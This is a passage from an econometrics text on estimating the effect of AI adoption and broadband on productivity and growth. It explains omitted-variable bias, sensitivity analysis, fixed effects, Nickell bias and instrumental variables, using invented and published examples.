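| Both, with interaction | 0.84 | varies with the score |

(The last figure is slightly below the published 0.86.)

These data also illustrate the omitted-variable formula. With the skills score in the regression, the coefficient on AI adoption is 0.023, and one more point of skills goes with 0.586 points of productivity growth. The slope of the score on AI adoption is 0.035. The formula gives 0.023 + 0.586 × 0.035 = 0.044, which is the coefficient on AI adoption without the score. If the score measures a common cause of AI adoption and productivity growth, omitting it almost doubles the estimate.

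But the score depends partly on judgement. Shin and Kang gave South Korea the lowest score for test results, although its students came second in the OECD in problem solving, because they regard that test as a measure of ordinary human capital. They raised Israel from an average of 2.33 to 3 because of its start-up culture. Both decisions fit their theory, since productivity growth is low in Korea and high in Israel. They report that they set the scores before looking at the productivity data, and that lowering Israel's score makes little difference. Still, Korea's weak productivity growth is the puzzle that motivates the paper, so they must have known about it when they set the scores.

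R² measures how closely a regression fits the data, but a close fit doesn't establish causation. If good government caused both AI adoption and productivity growth, adoption could predict growth accurately without contributing to it. With only 20 countries, a single one can also change the fit a great deal. Leaving out South Korea raises the R² for AI adoption alone from 0.31 to 0.51. Only South Korea and Italy have the lowest skill score, so the estimate for low-skill countries is based on two observations. The 95 percent interval for the interaction, −0.001 to 0.057, includes zero, although the interaction passes the one-sided test that Shin and Kang argue is appropriate. They describe the analysis as illustrative and do not claim to identify a causal effect.

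### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

Since some factors will always be missing, researchers can ask how strong they would have to be to overturn a result. This is sensitivity analysis. The economist Emily Oster proposed a widely used method in 2019, which starts from what the observed controls do to the estimate. If they explain much of growth but barely move the coefficient, similar unobserved factors would probably not move it much either. A simplified version of the formula is:

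adjusted effect ≈ β₂ − d(β₁ − β₂)(Rmax − R₂) / (R₂ − R₁)

- β₁ and R₁ are the coefficient and R² without the controls, and β₂ and R₂ are the same figures with them.
- Rmax is the R² that the regression would have if it included every relevant factor.
- d is the strength of the missing factors' relationship with technology, relative to that of the observed controls. Oster suggests 1 as a benchmark.

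For the 20 countries, with the skills score as the control and Rmax and d both set to 1, the adjusted effect is 0.023 − 0.021 × 0.18 / 0.51, or about 0.016. To bring it to zero, the missing factors would need a relationship with AI adoption roughly three times as strong as the score's. This apparent robustness depends on the R² of 0.82, which leaves little for any missing factor to explain. A control that researchers adjust by hand can therefore make a result look more robust than it is.

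Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published another method in 2020, which does not assume that missing factors resemble the observed ones. It asks how much of the remaining variation in technology (A) and in growth (B) a missing factor would have to explain. The factor is strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero if:

B × A / (1 − A) ≥ t² / df

Here t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and df is the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. In the regression with AI adoption and the skills score, t is 2.7 and df is 17, so the right-hand side is 0.43. A missing factor that explained 47 percent of the remaining variation in both AI adoption and productivity growth would remove the whole effect. One that explained 12 percent of each would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant.

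Known factors can help us judge whether such a factor exists. The skills score explains 12 percent of the variation in AI adoption and 74 percent of the variation in productivity growth that adoption leaves unexplained. A second factor with those strengths would cut the coefficient from 0.023 to about 0.012. Controlling for institutions could reduce it further. If institutions explained 72 percent of the remaining variation in AI adoption, as in the Milken Institute's correlation, they would need to explain only about 17 percent of the remaining variation in growth to eliminate the effect. The 72 percent figure is probably too high, since controlling for skills would remove some of the correlation. Still, this possibility means that data from 20 countries cannot rule out a zero effect.

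### When AI and skills work only together

Even if researchers measured everything perfectly, they could not always separate the effect of AI on growth from that of staff training. Suppose a country grows by 2 percent with neither, 2 percent with either alone, and 3 percent with both. Each adds one point when the other is already in place. These contributions sum to two points, but growth rose by only one, so there is no correct way to say how much of the increase is due to AI.

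A regression can allow for this with an interaction term:

g = βT + δq + θTq

The effect of one more unit of AI use is then β + θq, where q is the level of skills or institutions. In Shin and Kang's data, the estimated effect of one more percentage point of AI adoption is about zero at a skills score of 1, 0.018 at 2 and 0.035 at 3. The coefficient on AI adoption itself, −0.018, is the estimated effect at a skills score of zero. The lowest possible score is 1, so the negative coefficient does not show that adoption is harmful. If the researcher measured skills as a deviation from the average, the same regression would give a coefficient of 0.026.

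Firm data from Denmark also suggest that AI and skills are complements. In a study by Warzynski, summarised by Calvino and colleagues, AI adoption was associated with about 3 percent more value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs). When the regression allowed AI to change the productivity of other inputs, technical and other workers both contributed significantly more in firms that used AI, while traditional capital contributed less.

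A researcher can still hold later training constant to ask what more AI would do at a given level of skills. A government needs to know this before it subsidises AI tools for firms whose staff will get no extra training. A regression that controls only for skills before adoption addresses the combined effect of AI adoption and the training that normally follows it, which matters more for a forecast of national growth.

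## What do country fixed effects solve, and what new errors do they bring?

Many factors that raise both technology adoption and growth hardly change from year to year. A country has the same coastline, climate and legal tradition in 2025 as in 2021. Country fixed effects remove all such constants, even unmeasured ones, because the regression compares each country only with itself in other years.

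### Subtracting each country's average

Adding country fixed effects gives the same estimate as the within transformation, which subtracts each country's average from its data. In the invented data below, each point of AI use adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth in both countries. Country A also grows one percentage point a year faster than country B because of its ports and commercial law.

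| Country and year | AI use (%) | Growth (%) | AI use minus average | Growth minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2023 | 20 | 3.0 | −4 | −0.2 |
| A, 2024 | 24 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 2025 | 28 | 3.4 | +4 | +0.2 |
| B, 2023 | 4 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.1 |
| B, 2024 | 6 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, 2025 | 8 | 1.4 | +2 | +0.1 |

A regression of growth on AI use in the original data gives a coefficient of 0.10, twice the true effect, because the country with more AI also has better ports and laws. The same regression on the deviations in the last two columns gives 0.05, the true effect.

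To see why this works in general, take the growth equation without controls and average it over time for each country:

gᵢₜ = βTᵢₜ + αᵢ + εᵢₜ

ḡᵢ = βT̄ᵢ + αᵢ + ε̄ᵢ

The average of a constant is the constant itself, so subtracting the second line from the first removes αᵢ:

gᵢₜ − ḡᵢ = β(Tᵢₜ − T̄ᵢ) + (εᵢₜ − ε̄ᵢ)

Subtracting each country's average over time removes geography, legal tradition and every other factor that stays constant. It also puts the average error ε̄ᵢ into every observation, so each observation contains the country's shocks from all years. This term causes several of the problems below.

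Year effects likewise remove what all countries have in common in a given year. With both country and year effects in the regression, the estimate depends only on differences between countries in how fast they change. AI use rose by 8 points in country A and 4 in country B, while growth rose by 0.4 points in A and 0.2 in B. Dividing the extra 0.2 points of growth by the extra 4 points of AI use again gives 0.05.

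### What fixed effects leave in

Anything that changes over time inside a country can still bias the estimate. Suppose country A also expanded its universities, which added 0.1 points to growth in 2024 and 0.2 points in 2025. The within-country estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.07, although AI's effect hasn't changed. A court reform or a shift from farming to electronics would also bias the estimate if it coincided with rising AI use.

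The important differences between countries are less likely to stay constant over a longer panel. A legal system may barely change in five years, but few countries have the same schools, regulators and industries as they did thirty years ago. However, some of the errors described below shrink only as the panel gets longer.

Fixed effects do not remove reverse causation either, and they can increase the bias it causes. If firms buy AI during a boom, AI use and growth rise together within the country. In an ordinary regression, permanent differences in AI use between countries reduce the resulting bias, but fixed effects remove those differences. In the earlier example of reverse causation, the false estimate rose from 0.12 to 0.40 when the variance of adoption shocks was reduced from four times the variance of growth shocks to the same value.

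### Why measurement error matters more

Suppose that the technology indicator equals true technology plus random noise. The noise has no relationship with growth, so it flattens the estimated slope:

estimate = β × V(T) / [V(T) + V(m)]

where V(T) is the variance of true technology and V(m) is the variance of the noise. Economists call this attenuation. The fraction is the signal share, the part of the measured variation that is real.

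Technology differs mostly between countries, and the within transformation discards those differences but keeps the noise that varies from year to year. In the following example, true AI use has a variance of 80 between countries and 5 within them, and the noise has a variance of 5.

| Variation used | True variance | Noise variance | Signal share | Estimate (true effect 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
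| All | 85 | 5 | 94% | 0.047 |
| Within countries | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.025 |
| Within countries, after year effects | 2 | 5 | 29% | 0.014 |
| Changes from one year to the next | 5 | 10 | 33% | 0.017 |

The third row assumes that 3 of the 5 units of true within-country variance come from a rise shared by all countries, which year effects remove. The last row assumes that half of each deviation from a country's average carries over to the next year. The change between two years includes the noise from both, while much of the true variation cancels out. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) describes this problem in income data, where incomes are more persistent than the errors in reporting them.

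Noise in AI data can be large. Statistics Denmark, the country's statistical office, compares several measures of AI adoption in Denmark. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put adoption at 28 percent in 2024 and the consultancy McKinsey put it at 70 percent, while Statistics Denmark's own survey gives 31 to 56 percent. A country fixed effect removes the error from differing definitions if that error is the same every year, but it doesn't remove the error from a change in definition. The Danish survey added generative AI in its 2024 round, so part of any increase that year could come from the new category.

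An insignificant estimate with fixed effects is therefore weak evidence that a variable has no effect. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) illustrates this with a study by Agnes Cornell, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell of whether good bureaucracies raise growth. With country and year fixed effects, the coefficient on an index of impartial administration was 0.153, with a p-value of 0.158. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 16 percent of the time. If the signal share were known to be 50 percent, a researcher could correct the coefficient by doubling it to 0.306. The standard error would also double, so the result would be no more significant, and the correction would show only that the data are compatible with a larger effect.

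Random noise can shrink a coefficient but cannot reverse its sign in a large sample, so if the ordinary estimate is positive and the fixed-effects estimate is negative, something else must be wrong. If both are positive and the second is smaller, either fixed effects removed the bias from omitted variables or noise shrank the estimate. In the table of two countries, the estimate fell from 0.10 to 0.05 because fixed effects removed the influence of ports and laws. But noise alone would produce almost the same two estimates if the true effect were 0.106 and the signal shares were 94 percent without fixed effects and 50 percent with them. A researcher needs outside evidence on data quality to tell these cases apart.

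### Nickell bias

With last period's income as a regressor, the growth equation is the same as one for the level of income:

ln yᵢₜ = ρ ln yᵢₜ₋₁ + βTᵢₜ + αᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here ρ, the persistence of income, equals one minus the convergence rate λ. Combining lagged income with country fixed effects in a short panel creates a bias that the economist Stephen Nickell derived in 1981.

If a country has a good harvest in 2023, its income rises that year, and this is the lagged income in the 2024 observation. The harvest also raises the country's average shock, which the within transformation subtracts from the 2024 shock. Lagged income is therefore high when the transformed error is low, and this negative correlation biases the estimate of ρ downward. The bias shrinks only with more years, which give each harvest less weight in the average. Adding countries does not help, because the same correlation arises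 in each of them.

A common approximation for the bias in ρ is −(1 + ρ) / (T − 1), where T is now the number of periods, but it is rough in panels this short. The next table compares it with Nickell's full formula for a regression without other variables and with a true ρ of 0.9.

| Periods | Approximate bias | Full formula | Estimate of ρ | Implied convergence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.38 | −0.39 | 0.51 | 49% |
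| 10 | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.66 | 34% |

The true convergence rate is 10 percent per period, so with six periods the estimate is almost five times the true rate. At low persistence, the approximation can overstate the bias. Nickell bias may explain part of the jump in the convergence rate that Islam found when he added country fixed effects, since he had only five periods.

The error then spreads to the technology coefficient. If technology does not respond to earlier growth, the bias in β is approximately:

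−(bias in ρ) × π

where π is the slope from regressing lagged income on technology, after subtracting country averages from both. Suppose that when AI use is one point above a country's average, the previous year's income was 0.1 percent above its own average, because AI use was already high and had already raised output. With six periods, the bias adds 0.39 × 0.1, or about 0.04 percentage points, to the true effect of 0.05. The immediate effect of AI looks almost twice as large as it is.

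However, the biased estimates make the long-run effect look too small. One more point of AI use eventually raises income by β / (1 − ρ), which is 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5 percent. The biased estimates give 0.09 / 0.49, or about 0.18 percent. A forecast of AI's effect on a country's income based on such a regression could therefore be too high for the first year and far too low for the long run.

If technology does respond to earlier growth, the bias in β can have the opposite sign. Klosin (2024), in *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators*, simulated 1,000 such panels, each with 1,000 units and five periods. The average estimate of the treatment effect was 0.469, close to the true effect of 0.5, but only 44 percent of the nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect. The estimate of persistence was much further off, at −0.03 instead of 0.2.

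Klosin derives a formula for the bias and subtracts an estimate of it, which brought the average treatment effect to 0.501. The more common remedy is GMM, which uses past values of the data as instruments. Klosin's correction requires that the outcome does not affect the treatment within the same period. For AI, this would mean that firms never buy more of it because the economy is booming that year, which is hard to accept in annual data.

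### Leaving out last year's income

Some researchers avoid Nickell bias by dropping the lagged outcome from the regression. Klosin shows that this creates another bias, which can arise even if technology is random. More AI use this year raises this year's income, which in turn raises next year's. With lagged income left out, that carry-over becomes part of next year's error. Fixed effects then subtract the country's average error, which includes next year's, from this year's error. This makes AI use correlated with the transformed error, even though it was unrelated to the original error in the same year.

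If technology is random and independent from year to year, the estimate approaches:

β × {1 − ρ / [T(T − 1)] × [T / (1 − ρ) − (1 − ρᵀ) / (1 − ρ)²]}

Klosin's paper has 1 − ρ² in the last denominator, but the derivation gives (1 − ρ)². When ρ is 0.9, the regression understates technology's effect on income by 39 percent with six periods and 35 percent with ten.

The problem is much smaller when the outcome is growth. Subtracting last year's income from this year's amounts to assuming that ρ is 1, which is nearly right when income is very persistent. The same calculation then gives an overstatement of about 4 percent for both panel lengths. Klosin estimates a persistence of about 0.95 for the level of GDP, so growth is the safer outcome if a researcher leaves out the lag.

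Klosin found a similar contrast in real data when re-estimating the effect of temperature on national economies, using a panel that Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken published in 2012. Controlling for past outcomes and correcting the Nickell bias changed the estimated effect on GDP growth by 10 percent and on the level of GDP by 120 percent.

Technology adoption, unlike weather, often depends on last year's GDP. When it does, leaving out past GDP also causes ordinary omitted-variable bias, which remains however long the panel is. Country-specific time trends do not solve this because they cannot capture how one year's shock carries over into the next. In Klosin's simulations, the bias from leaving out lagged GDP was always larger than the Nickell bias from including it.

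### Estimating effects several years ahead

A new technology may take years to affect output. To trace the delay, economists often use local projections, which are separate regressions relating technology today to the outcome one, two or more years later. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (Mei, Sheng and Shi, 2023) shows that with country fixed effects these regressions suffer from a form of Nickell bias, even when they include no lagged outcome.

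GDP in 2028 depends partly on new AI adoption in 2026 and 2027. A regression of GDP in 2028 on AI use in 2025 leaves those later changes in the error term. The within transformation subtracts the country's average AI use, which includes the same changes, from AI use in 2025, so the regressor becomes correlated with the error term. In the standard case that Mei and colleagues analyse, this biases the estimate towards zero, and the bias grows with the persistence of the variable and the length of the forecast. With 23 years of data, a persistence of 0.8 and a three-year horizon, their formula implies an estimate slightly more than half the true effect.

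The split-panel jackknife is a proposed correction for bias in fixed-effects estimates. The researcher estimates the effect in the full panel and in each half of the time period, doubles the full-panel estimate, and subtracts the average of the two half-panel estimates. If the true effect is β and the full-panel bias is b, the bias is about 2b in panels half as long, so the calculation gives approximately 2(β + b) − (β + 2b) = β.

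Mei and colleagues applied this to three well-known studies of financial crises and found larger losses each time.

| Study and type of shock | Loss of output, ordinary fixed effects | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Romer and Romer, financial distress | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Baron and co-authors, banking crises | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Mian and co-authors, household debt | 3.9% | 5.6% |

Those panels covered decades. With five years of AI data, each half would have two or three observations per country, too few for the correction to be reliable. A finding that AI's benefits fade after a few years could therefore come partly from the method.

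### World shocks that affect countries unequally

World events rarely affect all countries equally, and year effects remove only their average effect. Suppose a boom in demand for computer chips adds 1 percentage point to growth in country A, which makes chips, and 0.2 points in country B, which doesn't. The year effect removes the average, 0.6 points, which leaves growth 0.4 points too high in country A and 0.4 points too low in country B. AI use rose by 4 points more in country A, so this 0.8-point gap in growth adds 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 to the estimated effect of AI use. If the true effect is 0.05, the regression estimates 0.25.

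Economists describe this by splitting the error into two parts:

εᵢₜ = bᵢfₜ + vᵢₜ

The common factor fₜ is a world event, and bᵢ is country i's sensitivity to it. Country and year effects together remove bᵢfₜ completely only if every country has the same sensitivity or the factor never changes.

M. Hashem Pesaran's 2006 solution adds the yearly cross-country averages of growth and technology to the regression, with separate coefficients for each country. These averages move with world events, so the coefficients can absorb each country's sensitivity to those events. In 2009 Jushan Bai proposed estimating the common factors and each country's sensitivity to them directly. His procedure alternates between estimating β and extracting the factors from what remains, until neither changes. In their 2011 survey, *Econometrics for Grumblers*, Markus Eberhardt and Francis Teal urged growth researchers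 to take common factors seriously and to let the effects of inputs and technology differ between countries.

These methods need many years of data. Pesaran's approach gives each country its own constant and two coefficients of its own. In a panel of 27 countries and five years, that makes 81 coefficients to estimate from 135 observations, not counting the effect of technology. The effect of AI is especially hard to estimate if its use rises along a similar curve everywhere, because a country-specific multiple of the average curve can then reproduce most of the rise in each country, leaving little variation from which to estimate β. Models with common factors also still need the lagged outcome, because a world recession and the after-effects of a country's own recession influence its income separately.

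### The case for simpler estimators

Researchers usually study these errors one at a time, but a real growth regression can have all of them. William Hauk and Romain Wacziarg (2009), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Growth Regressions*, examined several at once. They generated data from the Solow model with known coefficients, then added measurement error and country differences correlated with saving, schooling and population growth.

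The between estimator, the simplest method, had the least bias overall. It averages each country's data over the whole period and runs one regression on the averages. It somewhat understated the speed of convergence. Fixed effects and the standard GMM estimator greatly overstated it and pushed the estimated effects of investment and schooling towards zero. These are the errors one would expect from Nickell bias and attenuation.

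Their result is a good reason to doubt that fixed effects always improve estimates. But it depends on how large omitted-variable bias is relative to the other errors, and that balance may differ for AI. In the previous section's invented example, omitting institutions raised the estimate from 0.02 to about 0.063, an error of 0.043. If institutions were constant, fixed effects would remove that error, but a signal share of 50 percent would lower the estimate to 0.01, leaving an error of 0.01, about a quarter as large. AI use is so closely related to income, white-collar work and institutions that comparing country averages is probably riskier than using fixed effects, even with poor data.

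Reporting both estimates is still worthwhile. If permanent advantages inflate the between estimate and noise shrinks the fixed-effects estimate, the true effect lies between them. But if a boom or a reform pushes up the fixed-effects estimate, both estimates could be too high.

### AI and labour productivity in Europe

Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, published in October 2026 by Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, relies on fixed effects. It finds a positive, statistically significant relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity in European countries between 2021 and 2025, but the abstract doesn't give its size. The links with productivity are strongest for image recognition and process automation among the technologies, and for marketing and sales among business functions. The abstract describes a relationship, which is a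 more cautious claim than the "effects" in the title.

Fixed effects are valuable here because European countries differ so much. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, against 5 percent in Romania, according to a policy note from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body (EESC, 2026). Denmark was also much richer and more productive than Romania long before generative AI. Comparing the two countries' levels would mostly reflect that history, and country fixed effects remove the part of it that stayed constant.

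Most of the recent change in AI use is common to the whole EU, where the share of firms using AI rose from 8 percent in 2023 to about 20 percent in 2025, so the regression also needs year effects. If productivity had risen by 1.2 percent everywhere for unrelated reasons, a regression with only country effects would give an estimate that each additional point of AI use raised productivity by 0.1 percent. With year effects, the estimate depends on which countries adopted AI faster than the rest. These differences are smaller than the overall rise, so noise in the surveys affects the estimate more.

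Many shocks in this period also affected countries unequally. The rise in energy prices in 2022 did the most harm where industry depended on Russian gas, and the recovery of travel after the pandemic helped economies that rely on tourism. These shocks could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how fast the affected countries adopted AI. Five years of data are too few for the common-factor methods to remove their effects.

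In such a short panel, a fixed-effects regression gives biased estimates whether it includes past productivity or not. If the persistence of productivity is 0.9, a regression that includes last year's level underestimates the persistence by about 0.46. Leaving it out understates the effect of AI by about 41 percent in the simple case where adoption is random.

The finding about particular technologies needs extra caution because the strongest of several estimates tends to be exaggerated, and firms that automate processes may also use other kinds of AI.

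Kjosevski, Petkovski and Stojkov (2027) study a similar panel of 27 EU countries from 2019 to 2024 in their forthcoming article *Labor in the Age of AI*. They relate growth in output per worker to AI readiness, using ordinary regressions, fixed effects and GMM, and find a modest positive effect in their preferred GMM version. Education and the quality of institutions were statistically insignificant, but this is weak evidence against an effect of either. Both change slowly and are hard to measure, so six years of data reveal little about their effects. Kjosevski and colleagues also treat country fixed effects as a control for regulation and for a country's capacity to absorb new technology. The fixed effects remove only the constant part of each, so they would miss a change such as a country training many more engineers after 2019, which could have improved both its AI readiness and its productivity.

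Reverse causation may be the most serious threat to the Eurochambres result. When orders pick up, firms can often produce more before they hire, so output per worker rises just as they spend more on software. Country fixed effects don't remove either change. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher needs adoption to rise for a reason unrelated to how well firms are doing.

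## Can an outside source of variation in technology serve as an instrument?

An instrument is a variable that shifts technology adoption and affects growth only through that adoption. Suppose some countries inherited dense telephone networks from the 1980s, which later made broadband cheaper to install. A boom today can't change how many telephone lines a country had forty years ago. If the old networks have no other connection with current growth, a researcher can compare countries with dense and sparse networks and attribute the difference in growth to broadband.

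In the invented data below, each broadband line per 100 people adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. A boom adds another 0.2 points and leads people to order two more lines per 100, and a slump does the opposite.

| Country | Old telephone network | Economy | Broadband lines per 100 people | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sparse | Slump | 18 | 1.7 |
| B | Sparse | Boom | 22 | 2.3 |
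| C | Dense | Slump | 22 | 1.9 |
| D | Dense | Boom | 26 | 2.5 |

An ordinary regression of growth on broadband gives 0.10, twice the true effect, because booms raise both. Two-stage least squares, the standard method with instruments, avoids this in two steps:

1. Regress broadband on the old network. The prediction is 20 lines for countries with sparse networks and 24 for those with dense ones.
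2. Regress growth on the predicted number of lines. Average growth is 2.0 percent in the first group and 2.2 percent in the second, so the slope is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, the true effect.

The method works here because booms are equally common in both groups and cancel out of the averages.

### Strength and exclusion

Let z be the instrument, with a value of 1 for a dense network and 0 for a sparse one:

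T = πz + v

g = βT + cz + u

Here π is the instrument's effect on technology, and c is any effect on growth that bypasses technology. The shocks u and v can be correlated with each other, as they are in a boom, but neither may be correlated with z. In a large sample, the estimate is then:

estimate = β + c/π

An instrument is strong if π is well away from zero. The exclusion restriction is that c is zero. If dense telephone networks helped firms in some other way that added 0.1 points to growth, the estimate in the example would be 0.05 + 0.1/4 = 0.075. With a π of 1 instead of 4, the same violation would raise it to 0.15, so a small violation causes more bias when the instrument barely affects technology.

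Researchers can measure an instrument's strength, but they cannot check exclusion directly because they do not observe the error term u. With two or more instruments for one technology, they can test whether each gives the same estimate. This test often misses violations, for example when the instruments share a flaw that biases their estimates in the same way.

If countries gain different amounts from technology, the estimate gives most weight to those whose adoption responds most to the instrument. Suppose a dense network raises broadband by 7 lines in half the countries, where each line adds 0.03 points to growth, and by 1 line in the other half, where each adds 0.19. The average effect of a line is 0.11 points, but the estimate is (7 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.19) / 8 = 0.05, close to the effect in the countries that respond strongly. Economists call this estimate a local average treatment effect,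 and interpreting it this way requires that the instrument doesn't reduce adoption in any country. An instrument for AI based on cheap electricity would mostly measure AI's effect in countries where power costs had held it back, so another valid instrument could give a different estimate.

### Old telephone networks and the broadband curve

Czernich, Falck and colleagues (2009), in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, used older telephone and cable networks to study broadband and growth in OECD countries from 1996 to 2007. (The 2011 journal version has the same main result.) Early broadband ran over the telephone network's copper wires or cable television's coaxial cables, so the reach of those networks before broadband limited how many people could eventually connect.

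New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. A logistic curve describes this S-shape:

Bᵢₜ = Kᵢ / (1 + exp[−s(t − τ)])

Kᵢ = k₀ + k₁telᵢ + k₂cableᵢ

Bᵢₜ is the number of broadband lines per 100 people and Kᵢ is the ceiling it approaches, which depends on the telephone and cable networks that existed before broadband. Every country has the same speed s and the same midpoint τ, the year when broadband reaches half its ceiling. Czernich and colleagues first estimated this curve, then related growth to the broadband penetration it predicted.

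Jahangard and Pourahmadi (2013), in *The Effects of Broadband Infrastructure on Economic Growth in Developing Countries*, applied the same method to 46 countries but left out cable television, which many of them lacked. They estimate that the curve has a speed of 0.79 and a midpoint in early 2007. Each additional telephone line per 100 people in 1999 raises the ceiling by 0.42 broadband lines per 100 people, so a country with 20 telephone lines per 100 people has a predicted ceiling of 7.9, and one with 10 has a predicted ceiling of 3.7. The predicted gap between them grows from 0.3 broadband lines per 100 people in 2004 to 2.8 in 2008.

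Because this gap widens, the method can include country fixed effects. A fixed effect would normally remove the old network because it is constant, but the network's predicted influence on broadband changes every year.

Czernich and colleagues found that 10 percentage points more broadband penetration raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. They made three checks:

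- The result held with country and year fixed effects.
- It held when they added the old networks to the growth regression, which allows for a direct linear effect on growth.
- The old networks predicted broadband but not the spread of mobile phones or computers. A country that was simply rich or quick to modernise would have been ahead in all three.

These checks rule out the most obvious objections, but the instrument is valid only if nothing besides broadband both raised growth and spread over time along a similar S-shaped path, going furthest where the old networks were densest. Telecom deregulation or a boom in financial services could have done so. The sample covers 25 countries over 12 years, but the instrument varies less than that suggests, because it consists of two fixed numbers per country and a curve that all the countries share. Coincidences in a handful of countries could therefore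 change the estimate a great deal.

### Could ten more broadband lines add 16 percent to income?

An extra 0.9 percentage points of growth a year raises income by 9 percent after ten years, and an extra 1.5 points raises it by 16 percent. The ifo Institute in Munich estimated in *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009) that Germany's income per person would have been 3.7 to 5.9 percent higher by 2007 if the country had raised its broadband use by 10 points in 2003.

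These are very large gains for ten more connections per 100 people. The OECD had 31.3 broadband lines per 100 people by 2016. At the estimated rate, those lines would have added 2.8 to 4.7 points to growth every year, which is more than the total growth of most rich countries, so the coefficient can't be a permanent effect. It might describe the years when firms were reorganising around broadband, but then it would be wrong to compound it over a decade. A one-time gain is easier to believe, such as the 2.7 to 3.9 percent higher income per person that the same ifo summary reports after a country introduced broadband.

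Later estimates are mostly in this lower range. *Economic benefits of new broadband network coverage and service adoption* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2025) covers fibre and mobile broadband in 32 OECD countries from 2002 to 2020, using fixed effects and instruments. A 1 percent increase in the use of fixed broadband raised GDP by 0.026 to 0.034 percent in the same year. A rise from 10 to 20 lines per 100 people would therefore add about 2 percent to GDP that year, and more over time. Building the networks had little effect by itself.

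Briglauer and colleagues also report a 2019 estimate by Pantelis Koutroumpis that the rise from 3.8 lines per 100 people in 2002 to 31.3 in 2016 added 4.34 percent to GDP in total. If lines increased steadily over those years, the coefficient from Czernich and colleagues would imply a total gain of 19 to 33 percent.

Others doubt that broadband penetration has a reliable effect. Its effect was statistically insignificant in the preferred model of *Broadband and economic growth* (Madden, Mayer and Wu, 2016). Faster connections raised growth, but the effect was significant only in six low-income countries with very little broadband. The Center for Global Development's *Overselling Broadband* (2011) also questions the evidence for a large effect.

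### When the instrument raises the estimate

If growth increases adoption, removing reverse causation should normally lower the estimated effect of technology, but in broadband studies instruments have often raised it. *Identifying the growth effect of internet penetration* (Cai and Wu, 2026) reports that the estimate of Czernich and colleagues was 0.07 points of growth per broadband line with ordinary least squares and 0.09 with instruments. In Jed Kolko's study of the United States, instruments raised the estimated growth effect of a 1 percent broadband expansion over seven years from 0.06 to 0.64 percent.

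Cai and Wu's own results for Chinese cities between 2005 and 2019 follow the same pattern. In an ordinary regression, income per person grew 0.41 points more when broadband penetration grew 10 percentage points more. With instruments, the estimate was 1.50 to 2.07 points. The instruments are the number of telephones each city had in 1984 and the ruggedness of its land, each multiplied by national broadband penetration.

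Such an increase could occur even if the instruments are valid. Random noise in the broadband data shrinks the ordinary estimate but not the instrumental one, and the cities whose broadband depends most on old telephones and flat land may also gain most from it. But old telephones and flat land could help a city grow in other ways, and dividing by their modest effect on broadband would then magnify the error. Cai and Wu acknowledge these other routes, so they multiply the instruments by national penetration. Their estimates also remained stable when they controlled for growth in road freight and passenger traffic. Still, university enrolment, car ownership and much else in China rose alongside national penetration, and flat, well-connected cities may have benefited more from those changes too.

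### One instrument for many causes of growth

Bazzi and Clemens (2009), in *Blunt Instruments*, argue that growth studies can invalidate each other's instruments. Suppose growth has two causes, x₁ and x₂, and the same instrument moves both:

g = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + u

A researcher who studies x₁ and leaves out x₂ will estimate:

β₁ + β₂π₂/π₁

where π₁ and π₂ are the instrument's effects on the two causes. The estimate is right only if x₂ has no effect on growth or the instrument doesn't move it.

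Suppose a researcher uses population as an instrument for foreign aid, and a small country receives 2 percentage points of GDP more aid than a large one but also trades 10 points more. If each point of trade adds 0.02 points to growth and aid adds nothing, the researcher will estimate that each point of aid adds 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.1 points. A second researcher who uses population as an instrument for trade will get the right answer, provided that population affects growth only through trade. The two studies can't both be right, though each may look reasonable by itself.

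Legal origin, meaning the tradition (such as British or French) from which a country's laws descend, is another popular instrument. Economists have used it in separate studies to predict bank lending, the formality of court procedures, inflation, the inequality of land ownership, years of schooling and the share of small firms. If legal origin affects growth through bank lending, it isn't a valid instrument for schooling in a regression that omits bank lending. Bazzi and Clemens conclude that it can be valid in at most one of these studies.

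Researchers have also used population size as an instrument for trade, the mix of goods a country exports and foreign aid, and related measures of country size as instruments for foreign investment. This reliance on population isn't always obvious. Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian (2008) built an instrument for aid from population, colonial ties and shared languages. Bazzi and Clemens found that this instrument's correlation with the logarithm of the recipient's population was between −0.93 and −0.95. The instrument became weak when they added population to the growth regression, and the results hardly changed when they used population alone as the instrument. Colonial ties and shared languages had contributed almost nothing, so defending their validity would not have shown that the instrument was valid.

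The argument has limits. Significant results for six variables do not mean that all six affect growth, since five could be proxies for the sixth. Population would still be a valid instrument for the total effect of trade if it affected growth only through trade, even if trade then attracted foreign investment. Bazzi and Clemens also accept that the bias in any one study may be small. But an author who reuses a popular instrument has to explain why its other published effects do not invalidate it.

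### Early internet as an instrument for AI

Early internet infrastructure is a tempting instrument for AI adoption. Countries that went online early have more programmers, more digital data and more firms that use cloud computing, all of which make AI easier to adopt. The infrastructure also predates generative AI by decades, so an AI boom can't have caused it.

The broadband studies are the main reason to reject early internet access as an instrument for AI adoption. If broadband raises growth, early internet access can affect growth through channels other than AI. The data of Czernich and colleagues end in 2007, long before firms could use generative AI, so AI cannot account for the effect of broadband they found. New submarine cables have the same drawback because they speed up every online service.

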